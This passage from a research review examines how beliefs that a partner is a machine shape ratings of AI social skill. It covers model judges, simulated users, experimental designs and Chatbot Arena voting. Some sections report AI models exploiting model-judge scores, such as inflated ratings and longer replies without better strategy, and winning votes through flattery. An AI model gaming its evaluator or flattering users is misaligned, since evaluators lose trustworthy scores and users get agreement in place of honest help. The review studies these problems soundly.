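Both models guessed 50, so the students had overestimated them. The mistake didn't affect the result, because any guess below 50, including zero, would have won. In another game, such a mistake could lead to a large loss.

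Players in the games above could not talk to the models. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), partners did exchange messages before each of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Some of the 1,152 Chinese students in the study played with each other, and others played with GPT-4, which had instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair version balanced both players' interests but slightly favored its own.

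When the researchers told students what their partner was, the students cooperated with the fair machine about as often as with people. They cooperated less with the selfish machine, and about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative one. The cooperative machine consistently kept its promises, and students rated it as more trustworthy and likable than human partners. They could evidently think well of a machine and still take advantage of it, so a high rating is a poor predictor of how people will behave.

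Students agreed to cooperate with the fair machine more often than with each other, but they also broke more of those agreements, so the machine's success does not show that they treated it exactly like a person. The main results were the same when students knew only that their partner could be a human or a machine. This suggests that the machines' behaviour caused much of the difference between the three versions.

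### What people tell a machine

On average, people reveal about as much to machines as to other people, according to the 146 studies that Zhou, Corbett and colleagues combined. Students in Kleinert and colleagues' friendship experiment wrote slightly less to a partner they believed was an AI, but a shorter answer can be just as personal.

The similar averages may also hide opposite effects. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people feared judgment less from an AI, which could make it easier to admit to a gambling debt. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to criticise a product when talking to a bot, because nobody has to save face. But someone who doubts that a machine cares may see no point in describing how the debt has affected their marriage.

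A chatbot that learns about a user's debt in the first message might seem more perceptive than a counsellor who hears about it after half an hour, even though the user told the chatbot more at the start.

### An invented bargain

In an invented example, a model is selling a used bicycle and aims to get at least £165. Buyer and seller each make three offers, and the price is halfway between their last ones. The model sends the same messages to two buyers, asking for £200, then £190, then £180. Anna believes the seller is a person, and Ben believes it is a machine.

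| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's offers | £120, £140, £160 | £120, £125, £130 |
| Model's last offer | £180 | £180 |
| Price | £170 | £155 |
| Did the model reach its goal? | Yes | No |

Anna raises her offer because the seller has come down twice and she wants to be fair. Ben sees no need to be fair to a machine. The model would get a higher score with Anna on a goal measure like SOTOPIA's, but it made the same moves both times, so the £15 gap can't reflect a difference in its skill.

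With only two buyers, the gap might also have nothing to do with belief, because Ben may bargain hard with everyone. If a researcher assigned the labels to many buyers at random and the gap remained, the researcher could conclude that the belief caused it. The average price among buyers who knew the truth would be a good estimate of what these moves would earn a shop that tells similar customers it uses a model.

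The researcher could not conclude that the model is a worse negotiator than a human seller who gets £170 from buyers who know he is human. Those buyers may have made concessions that Ben would not make to a machine. If the model got £170 from buyers like Anna, that would not show how well it would do once they knew it was a machine.

A real model would probably also react to the buyer. Suppose it responds to Ben's small concessions with a last offer of £170, which lowers the price to £150. The model's own decision cost it the extra £5, but it made that decision in a harder negotiation than the one with Anna. To judge whether the decision was a mistake, the researcher would need to know what price another seller could have got from Ben if he also believed that seller was a machine.

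## What is lost when models stand in for users and raters

The bicycle experiment would need hundreds of buyers, and many researchers would now use a language model to play them. A *model judge*, a second model that scores conversations in place of human raters, could then grade the seller. This costs far less than paying people. A simulated buyer can also bargain with twenty versions of the seller without getting tired or learning from one bargain to the next. Researchers can also instruct randomly chosen simulated buyers to be disagreeable, a trait they can't randomly assign to people.

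Simulation leaves out Ben's belief that the seller is a machine. A simulated buyer has no such belief unless its instructions include one, and then its offers only show how a model portrays a sceptic. Simulation therefore makes it easier to compare two sellers without the influence of expectations, but it can't show how customers would respond to either.

Model judges may also be swayed by labels. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when it was labelled as human-written. Thirteen models did the same task and also favoured text with a human label, even when the other passage was labelled "written by an award-winning AI". The study tested literary style rather than social skill, but a model judge that is told which speaker is the machine may rate that speaker lower, as people do.

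### How well GPT-4 agreed with people

SOTOPIA, the role-play test described earlier, relies on GPT-4's scores. To check them, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 200 randomly chosen episodes on the same seven scales. The raters agreed moderately with each other (kappa = 0.503, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The table shows how closely GPT-4's scores followed the average human score.

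| Score | Correlation when models played the characters | Correlation when people played them |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Secret | 0.22 | Not reported |

GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human raters in judging whether a character got what it wanted, but a poor one in judging whether the character behaved believably or learned anything. When its scores differed from the human average, they were more often too high than too low.

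The correlation for secrets is low partly because hardly any character gave one away, so nearly all the scores were close to zero and varied little. The high correlation for goals may overstate GPT-4's ability as a judge, because the models ranged from very weak to strong, and a judge that can tell those apart may still be unable to rank two good models.

### Training on a judge's scores

A judge's mistakes matter more once a model learns from them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in three steps:

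1. GPT-4 invented new social tasks, 100 for each round of training.
2. Two copies of GPT-4 acted out the tasks, GPT-4 scored how well each character reached its goal, and Mistral learned to imitate the conversations with high scores.
3. Mistral acted out tasks with a copy of itself and trained on its own conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly.

On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model and itself nearly equal scores for reaching their goals, 5.71 and 5.89 out of 10. Human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25. GPT-4 therefore overrated itself by 0.64 points and the trained model by 1.42, and its overrating of the trained model grew as training went on. Training did help, since human ratings also rose, but they rose less than GPT-4's ratings.

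Suppose a model holds 100 conversations and reaches its goal in 40. The judge approves all 40, along with 10 failures that ended on a friendly note. The model then trains on these 50 conversations, a fifth of which are failures. In the next round it produces more friendly failures, the judge approves those as well, and the scores rise faster than the number of goals reached. If the same judge also scores the final evaluation, the results won't reveal the problem.

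The researchers did not establish what GPT-4 was overrating in their experiment, but a later study gives a concrete example of what a model judge can overrate. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained small models on a model judge's scores, and the replies grew longer without any better strategy. They added a penalty for length, and one model used 647 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn with it and 1,617 without it.

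With the penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.06 on the hard tasks, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o, which was again the judge. Three people compared conversations in pairs. They preferred the new method to three other training methods and found no sign that it had exploited the judge. This is encouraging, but all the models they compared had been through special training. In the earlier experiment, the overrating became obvious when the trained model was compared with GPT-4, which had not had that training. The human raters here made no such comparison.

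### Newer judges

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for using models as judges. Experts, online workers and three models rated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. Typical agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The online workers agreed less with the experts.

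Experts agreed well on whether the supporter had given unsolicited advice (0.69), which anyone can see in the transcript. They agreed less on whether the supporter had shown understanding (0.43). The model tended to have trouble with the same questions as the experts. People wrote all the support in these conversations, so the study doesn't test how fairly a model judges support written by another model. All the ratings also came from onlookers, so even the experts were guessing whether a reply would make someone feel understood.

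Another high agreement figure may be partly due to the judge seeing who won in the transcript. In *SocialGym* (2026), a recent Qwen model scored players in competitive games on SOTOPIA's scales, and in 92.5% of pairs it gave the higher score to the player who had done better. The figure was still 81% without the goal score, perhaps because winners behaved better in the ways the other scales measure, or because the model rated them higher for winning.

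In *Sentipolis* (2026), a model judge's ratings of simulated characters agreed with those of trained linguists at 0.825 (Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa) when the researchers pooled all the scales, but at no more than 0.732 on any single scale. Pooling can raise alpha because all the raters give higher marks on some scales than on others. For Social Arena, Wang and colleagues paid for human votes because they found that current models' verdicts still differed substantially from people's.

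### One writer for both sides

Simulated conversations can also be unrealistic because of what the characters know. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) ran SOTOPIA's scenes in three ways with the models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In the first, one model wrote the whole dialogue and knew both characters' private goals. In the second, two models each played one character and knew only that character's goal. The third was like the second, except that each model could also read the other character's goal and secrets.

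GPT-4 scored the characters much higher for reaching their goals when one model wrote the whole dialogue. Buyers and sellers made a deal in 94% of these dialogues, compared with 30% when two models bargained with separate information. In the scene where two characters look for a mutual friend, a single model had access to the answer and had the characters "guess" it, so the friend's name came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate models.

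The third set-up, in which the models could read each other's goals, helps to explain the difference. These models did about as well as the single writer at finding the friend, so shared knowledge was enough for that task. They did clearly worse than the single writer at bargaining. A single writer can have both sides agree at any point, but a model that knows what the other side wants still doesn't have to give in.

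Human readers found the single writer's dialogues more natural, so reading them would not expose the problem. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of these dialogues and had it play one character again. After training, it made a deal 93% of the time but hardly improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to be agreeable, but it still tried to guess names it could no longer know.

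Tests like SOTOPIA avoid this problem by keeping goals private, but papers don't always say which set-up they used. For one 2023 simulation, the researchers had to check the code to find out.

### Customers who rarely get annoyed

Keeping a simulated user's goals private does not make it behave like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with a customer service agent built on GPT-5.2.

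The models playing customers were too easy to serve. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a model would open with a full name, e-mail address, order number and date. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the models.

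The automatic check for task completion was crude. Customers considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as incomplete. But the same check applied to both groups, so it can't easily explain why the agent did better with models.

When GPT-5.1 answered the survey that people had filled in after their conversations, it rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than they had, a difference of more than half the width of the scale. It also gave a much higher rating for willingness to use the agent again. Using a stronger model to play the customer didn't reliably help, and when the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in their data, it became less like them overall.

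*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent tuned on simulations could serve these speakers worse without anyone noticing.

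These are customer service tasks, and the people in them were playing a role too. The next comparison is closer to social skill.

### The same scenarios with real people

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both an AI agent and its human user. They then had 290 Americans take the user's place. In all five scenarios, the agent and the user had partly conflicting aims.

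In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the high-stakes version, each side lost a point for every point the other gained. In the low-stakes version, the candidate cared less about the start date, which left room for a trade. In the other three scenarios, the AI had a reason to hide something. In one it was selling an unsuitable product, in another it was introducing people whose professional interests didn't match, and in the third it was playing down travel restrictions to prevent a panic.

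The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability, attention to the user's beliefs and intentions, and *transparency* (a transparent AI sometimes showed the user its private reasoning). They also told each simulated user to be high or low in extraversion and in agreeableness, while the real participants filled in a personality questionnaire.

In the simulated hiring talks, the candidates' personality mattered most, and the AI's attributes made little difference. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones showed more empathy but won fewer points. With real candidates, the AI's attributes mattered most, especially its transparency, and personality made little difference. Transparency lowered people's ratings of the AI's expertise, believability and truthfulness, and of how far they had reached their own goals. It was also associated with fewer points in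 the high-stakes talks and more in the low-stakes talks.

The contrast was less clear in the other three scenarios, because transparency already mattered in some of the simulations. But its effects could change direction between simulated and real users. In the simulated sales conversations, a model judge rated the transparent AI as less truthful. With real customers, the judge rated it as more truthful, but the customers rated it as less truthful. Perhaps the judge was rating what the AI said, while the customers were reacting to what it had thought of hiding. For example, someone who reads "I'd rather not mention the weak battery" and is then told about the battery has been given honest information, but also has a reason to distrust the seller.

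The comparison of personality effects is weaker than it looks. Of the 290 participants, 265 were high in agreeableness and only 25 were low, with just two of those 25 in the travel scenario. With so few disagreeable people, any effect of agreeableness would have been hard to detect. Extraversion was more evenly divided, 118 to 172, and its effects were also weaker with people than in the simulated hiring talks. Even so, a model told to be extraverted may be more extraverted than most people who score above the middle on a questionnaire.

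The researchers used *causal discovery*, in which an algorithm searches for the network of causes and effects that best fits the data and gives each link a weight. It doesn't test whether a link could be due to chance. Each scenario had only 58 people, spread over several versions of the AI, so some links would probably change in a repeat of the study. Links from the AI's attributes are more trustworthy than links from people's personalities, because the researchers assigned the attributes at random. Another limitation is that GPT-4o was the only model that played the simulated users.

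### Simulated users who see a mind

A November 2026 simulation with much newer models had similar results. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied what makes users treat an assistant as having a mind. They ran 23,400 conversations between models and gave the simulated users 13 different characteristics, one at a time. They counted user messages that treated the assistant as something that thinks, feels or judges, for example by asking "What do you think?"

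Nine of the 13 characteristics raised the share of such messages. Anxiety about close relationships raised it by 13.4 percentage points, extraversion by 12.1 and an unmet need for company by 10.2. Telling the simulated users that they trusted AI made little difference. The effect of an unmet need for company fits the three-factor theory's prediction about lonely people. But a model told that it wants to be listened to may be acting that out, and it may have learned the theory from its training text.

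The assistant's manner had little effect on what simulated users wrote. A flattering assistant presented itself as having a mind 15.2 points more often, but simulated users' messages changed by only 1 point. Real users are probably more responsive. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants found a chatbot more human-like when it behaved in more human ways. That finding concerns human-like behaviour rather than flattery, and ratings rather than messages, but Yan and colleagues themselves cite the hiring experiment as a reason to suspect that simulation exaggerates the user's role and understates the assistant's.

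The results also depended on which model played the user. Anxiety about relationships added 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The overall share of messages that attributed a mind ranged from 17.8% to 52.9%. A researcher who used only one of these models could have reported a large effect or almost none.

The large number of conversations makes the measure look more certain than it is. Models labelled the messages, and the final check against two trained human coders covered 30 messages. Users attributed a mind to the assistant in only six or seven of them. People also ask a chatbot "What do you think?" without believing that it thinks. When the researchers left out such requests for an opinion, the effects of anxiety and extraversion shrank by about half but remained significant.

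### Where simulation is good enough

Simulation works best for questions about what a model does. A developer can use it to test whether a new version forgets its goal after ten turns or gives away a secret. If the new version fails, someone should read the transcript, because the simulated user may have caused the failure. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers understated how well agents did on hard tasks.

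Simulated users are useful for comparing many models quickly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the full comparison with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. Model judges can count visible features of a transcript, such as questions and unsolicited advice, once a researcher has checked the judges against experts on similar conversations.

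Simulated users allow tests that would be wrong to run on people. Yan and colleagues paired distressed simulated users with an assistant told not to refer them to other people or professionals. In the conversations that the researchers read, assistants usually still directed suicidal users to a crisis line or to people the users knew. This is useful evidence about the assistants, but the researchers warn that the simulated users' weak response to flattery is not evidence that a flattering assistant is safe for people.

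Simulation can also suggest what to study next. Yan and colleagues propose testing whether anxiety about relationships and an unmet need for company lead real people to see a mind in a chatbot, since both had an effect with three of the four models that played users.

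## How to design a study that separates skill from expectation

Researchers can vary what people believe about their conversation partner separately from what the partner says, then calculate how much each affects people's judgments. A study with real users can't remove the effect of expectations entirely, because people bring them to every conversation.

### Crossing the actual source with the stated source

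Suppose researchers collect replies to people who described their troubles, half written by a model and half by people. They randomly label each reply as written by a human or by a machine, regardless of who wrote it, and readers rate its empathy from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

| Who wrote the replies | Label "human" | Label "machine" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
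| People | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Average | 5.3 | 5.0 | |

The model's replies average 5.4 and the human replies 4.9, so the *source effect* is +0.5. Replies labelled "machine" average 5.0 and those labelled "human" 5.3, so the *label effect* is −0.3. The machine label lowers ratings of the model's replies by 0.4 points but ratings of the human replies by only 0.2. The difference between these two drops, −0.2, is the *interaction*.

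A study with only truthful labels would compare the model's replies labelled "machine" (5.2) with the human replies labelled "human" (5.0). The model's lead, here 0.2, always equals the source effect plus the label effect, because the averages for the falsely labelled replies cancel out when you add the two effects. Truthful labels alone can't separate the effects, since a lead of 0.2 could also come from a source effect of 0.2 and no label effect, or from a source effect of 1.0 and a label effect of −0.8.

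A clinic deciding whether to offer an openly labelled chatbot needs the 0.2 figure, but the 0.5 figure is the relevant one for judging whether the model writes more comforting replies than these people do. Both figures come from readers' impressions, so neither directly measures demonstrated skill.

Interactions are hard to detect. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and a separate group of 100 people rates one reply each for each of the four combinations of source and label. The standard error is then 0.12 for the source and label effects and 0.24 for the interaction. A label effect of 0.3 would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, but an interaction of 0.2 would be less than one. Detecting that interaction as clearly as the label effect would take 900 people per combination. A small study that finds no significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that the label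 affects both kinds of text equally.

Festor and colleagues used this crossed design in their break-up experiments, with 50 texts from each source. Differences between individual texts accounted for about 19% of the variation in quality ratings in the first run, so researchers who used only one text from each source could mistake an unusually good text for a difference between the sources.

That run also included a group that saw no label. On average, this group rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 4.08, compared with 4.13 under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label. The human advice averaged 3.60 without a label, 3.64 under the human label and 3.52 under the AI label. In both cases, the AI label seemed to lower ratings more than the human label raised them. The differences were too small to be sure, but a study can only detect this pattern if it includes an unlabelled group.

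False labels deceive people, so researchers have to tell participants the truth afterwards. A milder option is to randomly give some readers a true label and others none. This measures what changes when people learn the truth, although the readers without labels will make their own guesses.

In a live conversation, the label also changes what users write, which in turn changes the model's replies. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by showing the finished conversations to new readers who don't know which label the user saw. If these readers rate the model's replies lower in conversations where users believed it was a machine, the replies themselves were probably worse.

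### Hiding identity and asking for guesses

Researchers comparing several models can keep reputation out of the ratings by hiding the models' names. Morabito and colleagues, who varied the descriptions of six models in their experiment, recommend either hiding a model's identity or measuring what users expect of it. They point out that hiding the name works only if users can't recognise the model from its answers. *InterPol* (2026) shows that a trained program can identify models from anonymous answers. People are probably worse at this, but many can recognise the general manner of a chatbot. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers kept most of their bias toward their own answers after the names were removed.

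Researchers can check how well they have hidden the source of the replies by asking each reader to guess it. Suppose nobody in the invented study sees a label, and readers guess that a machine wrote 70% of the model's replies and 30% of the human replies. If a guess has the same effect on ratings as a label, the model's replies will average 5.32 and the human replies 4.94. The gap is 0.38 rather than 0.5 because the readers' guesses reintroduce part of the label effect.

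It is best to ask readers to guess the source after they rate the reply, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for machines. But their opinion of the reply may then influence the guess. Researchers can therefore use the guesses to check whether the source stayed hidden, but they can't reliably measure the effect of a label by comparing ratings from readers who guessed "human" with ratings from readers who guessed "machine".

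### Measuring expectations before the conversation

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants answered 14 questions about what it would be like to share an emotional experience with an AI and with a human. On average, they expected 0.79 points more emotional support from the human than from the AI, but also 1.32 points more judgment. They then had a five-minute conversation with their partner and answered the same questions about it.

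The AI gave 1.07 points more emotional support than people had expected. Participants who had chosen a human and got one received 0.69 points less than they had expected. Final ratings alone would not have shown either difference.

Morabito and colleagues also asked matching questions before and after use, such as "I think that I will find this chatbot useful" and "I found this chatbot useful". They asked participants how often they used chatbots and how comfortable they were with them, but not what they already thought of the models named on the page. Someone who had heard that GPT-5 was a letdown may have had low expectations whatever they read on the page.

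Asking participants about their expectations can change them. A person who has just stated that chatbots can't give emotional support may rate the conversation harshly to stay consistent, or may notice signs of support they would otherwise have missed. Researchers can test for this by asking only a random half of the participants about their expectations. If the two halves rate the conversation similarly, the questions probably had little effect on the ratings.

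If researchers measure expectations before participants see a label, they can use them to explain some of the differences between people and estimate the label's effect more precisely. If they measure expectations afterwards, the label may already have changed them. Suppose the machine label lowers the final rating by 0.3 points in total. If it also lowers expectations by one point, and each one-point drop lowers the rating by 0.2, a statistical model that holds expectations constant would show a label effect of only −0.1.

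Measuring people's expectations gives weaker evidence that expectations affect ratings than randomly assigning them does. For example, the readers of break-up advice who thought well of AI may have rated the advice higher simply because they tend to give high ratings.

### Checking the label and watching what people do

Dropping participants who misremember the label can leave groups that are no longer comparable, as in the experiment with doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to medical questions. It is safer to check that participants know the label before the first reply, while they can still reread it. Morabito and colleagues, for example, had participants pass a three-question test about the model's page before they started work.

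Researchers should also report the result for everyone they assigned to a label, including those who missed it. This result will understate the label's effect on people who notice it. If a quarter of readers miss the label and are unaffected by it, an effect of −0.3 on the rest will average −0.225 across the whole group. But the groups remain comparable, and many people miss labels in ordinary life too.

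Ratings are also safer when researchers record what people did, such as how much they wrote, whether they came back, or how much money they entrusted to the partner. Someone who marks every question "agree" out of politeness may still leave after two messages. But beliefs affect behaviour as well as ratings, so researchers need to compare behaviour across the same combinations of source and label. They also need to choose which behaviour to measure in advance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a more human-like chatbot led people to write more but not to entrust it with more money, so a researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either an effect or no effect.

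### When "very empathetic" means "for a machine"

Someone who calls a five-year-old a good swimmer usually means good for a five-year-old. Psychologists call this *shifting standards*. People use the same words for different groups but judge each member against what they expect of its group. Since people expect far less empathy from machines than from humans, "very empathetic" may indicate less empathy when it describes a chatbot than when it describes a person.

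Suppose someone writes a message about five worries, and a rater expects a person's reply to address three of them and a machine's reply to address one. The person's reply addresses four and the machine's addresses two. Each addresses one more than expected, so the rater may give both 6 out of 7 for understanding, although the person's reply addressed twice as many worries.

Shifting standards can also hide a label effect. If the label lowers a rating by 0.5 because raters doubt machines, but raises it by 0.4 because they apply a more lenient standard, the measured label effect will be only −0.1.

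One solution is to show readers two replies together and ask them to pick the better one. Readers then judge both by the same standard, especially if they don't know who wrote them. The choice doesn't show whether either reply was good, though, and people may prefer a reply for reasons other than social skill. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

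Another solution is to give participants' choices real consequences. For example, people who choose to wait for a human reply when an AI's is available immediately give up time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked participants, who didn't know which model they had used, whether a later conversation should be with the same chatbot or a different one. The researchers carried out one such choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave them a small incentive to answer honestly. Choices with consequences reflect what people want overall, including any wish for a human reader, so they are a better measure of preference than of skill.

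The third solution is to count concrete behaviours. Researchers can check whether the reply mentioned the writer's guilt, or how many of its questions depended on something the writer had said. *SENSE-7* (2025) does this by turning scales of human empathy into behaviours that people can observe in an AI. A count means the same for a person and a machine. But a high count doesn't always reflect social skill, because a reply can mention all of the writer's worries in a tactless order, and a model can learn a template that scores well.

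### Whether a scale works alike for people and machines

Many researchers use Godspeed, a set of questionnaires developed for judging robots. In the section on perceived intelligence, people rate a machine on scales between opposites such as incompetent and competent, ignorant and knowledgeable, or irresponsible and responsible. These words may mean different things when applied to a person and to a machine. A responsible friend keeps promises and admits mistakes, but people might call a chatbot responsible because it refuses to help with something dangerous.

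Morabito and colleagues averaged the five Godspeed pairs with a sixth, artificial and natural. This caused no problem in their experiment, because everyone rated a language model. But suppose another researcher used the same average to compare a model with a person, and the two got equal marks on the first five pairs. If the person got 7 for naturalness and the model got 2, the person would score 0.83 points higher on "intelligence".

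For a fair comparison, a scale has to work the same way for human and machine partners. A person and a machine who are equally good at something should get the same ratings for it. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether answers to the questions correlate in the same way for both groups, and whether any question gives one group unusually high or low ratings given its ratings on the rest. "This partner shares my feelings" would probably fail for machines. The check requires several questions about each quality. Festor and colleagues used one question for each kind of empathy, which kept their survey short but made the check impossible.

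Some questions make sense only for machines, such as how human-like a chatbot seems. The answers are hard to compare with anything because nobody knows what a person should score.

### Anonymous voting

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known example of direct comparison with hidden names. A visitor types a message, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Arena reveals the names after the vote and ranks the models by the votes. It uses the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

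In this set-up, voters wrote the message themselves, so they know what they wanted, unlike an onlooker. They also can't favour an answer for carrying a famous company's name, so most worries about advertising and reputation don't apply directly. But voters may ask about anything, so a high rank is only loosely related to social skill, and several other influences on their votes remain even with the names hidden.

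The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which identified 64 unreleased models from ten companies, mainly by asking them who they were. But if a regular visitor recognises a model by its manner and doesn't say so, the site can't discard that vote.

Presentation also influences votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group then running the site, reported that the ranking changed once it accounted for length and formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% better odds of winning, and one with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% better odds. In an otherwise even match, that would mean about a 53% and a 54% chance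 of winning, respectively.

Such small advantages add up when models have consistent habits. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for 13 features of style, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and one fell by 48. The adjusted ranking may not measure ability any better, since it did not clearly agree more with independent tests. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and the adjustment would then remove something voters were right to value. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

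Votes also depend on tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used a model to classify the tone of answers and then adjusted the ranking for it. In Arena's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some visitors asked the models to insult them. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the models that fell after the adjustment. Arena said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limits the ranking to publicly available models.

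Flattery is the most important remaining influence on judgments of social skill. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade how far answers agreed with a claim the user had made. In 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer agreed more than the losing one 28.4% of the time and less 19.8% of the time. This difference of 8.6 percentage points is modest, and agreeing is often right, but the difference was 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral question or another person.

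Suppose a man writes that his sister is selfish for missing his party, but mentions that she was in hospital. An answer that takes his side has an advantage in Arena's vote, though a tactful objection would show more social skill. Hiding the models' names can't correct this, because the voter likes the answer itself. How researchers collect the votes may matter more. Paid annotators in five countries compared answers for a study of differences in values. On the same kind of claim, the answers they preferred were slightly less agreeable than the ones they rejected (−2.3 points). The annotators, models and instructions all differed from Arena's, so it is unclear which of these explains the different result.

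### Voters who became harder to please

The "both are bad" button lets researchers see standards shift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only fixed model versions, so changes to the models could not explain any change in the verdicts.

In their account, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold:

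max(q₁, q₂) < r

Here, q₁ and q₂ are the perceived quality of the two answers, and r is the threshold. If q₁ is 6, q₂ is 5 and r is 5.5, the first answer wins. If r rises to 6.5, both answers count as bad, although the first is still better.

The votes fit this account. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start. The comparison was less stable in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

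The same voters became harsher over time, as far as the researchers could tell from internet addresses. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher in their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, perhaps because they had used better models elsewhere. The language, subject and difficulty of the messages did not explain the rise in harshness. But the researchers didn't have the text of the messages, so people may have started asking for things these models did badly without that change showing up in the categories.

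An average of 5.2 for empathy in 2026 may therefore be more impressive than the same average in 2024. To compare years, researchers can include some of the same old replies in every study. If ratings of these replies have fallen by 0.4, part of any fall in the other ratings is probably due to a change in the raters. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by using votes on other models to correct each model's trend. After this correction, the average rise in "both are bad" votes shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

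### Who the humans are

The source effect depends on the human replies as much as on the model's. If the researchers in the invented study replaced their human writers with better ones, whose replies averaged 5.7 with the human label and 5.5 with the machine label, the source effect would fall from +0.5 to −0.2. The claim "AI is more empathetic than humans" could then become false even though the model's replies hadn't changed.

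In most of the experiments on empathy, the humans were strangers. The human listeners in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* were other participants who had five minutes and were told to be supportive. People's preference for an AI or a human seems to depend on who the human is. When the choice was between an AI and another participant, 63% to 76% chose the AI. In a later study by the same researchers, where "a human" could have meant a friend or a therapist, more people preferred the human for personal matters.

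A fair comparison group is the people users would otherwise turn to. For a chatbot on a crisis line, that means trained volunteers with the usual amount of time. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, the useful comparison may be no conversation at all.

### Which users, how long and which model

Many researchers recruit participants through websites that pay people to join studies. All 162 people in Morabito and colleagues' experiment lived in the United States and had completed more than 100 earlier studies. Such experienced participants may notice a study's hidden purpose sooner, or read a stranger's troubles with less feeling. Festor and colleagues warn that readers who badly need comfort may respond differently from those who don't. Large public samples are not necessarily better. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, although excluding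 them hardly changed the result.

Rating habits differ between countries, so researchers should calculate the source and label effects within each country and compare those effects rather than the raw ratings. Besides translating the survey, they should consider the language of the chatbot's instructions and whether the model is available in each country. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the chatbot spoke each participant's language but followed English instructions. The researchers had also planned to include China, but could not access the OpenAI model there.

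A single session mostly shows participants' first impressions, which can change whether they choose an AI or a human next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 70.1% of participants who had talked to an AI for five minutes preferred an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a further study, 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and their preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans only when the conversations became personal. By the fourth week, a person's expectations may therefore have changed, and they may rate the same reply differently.

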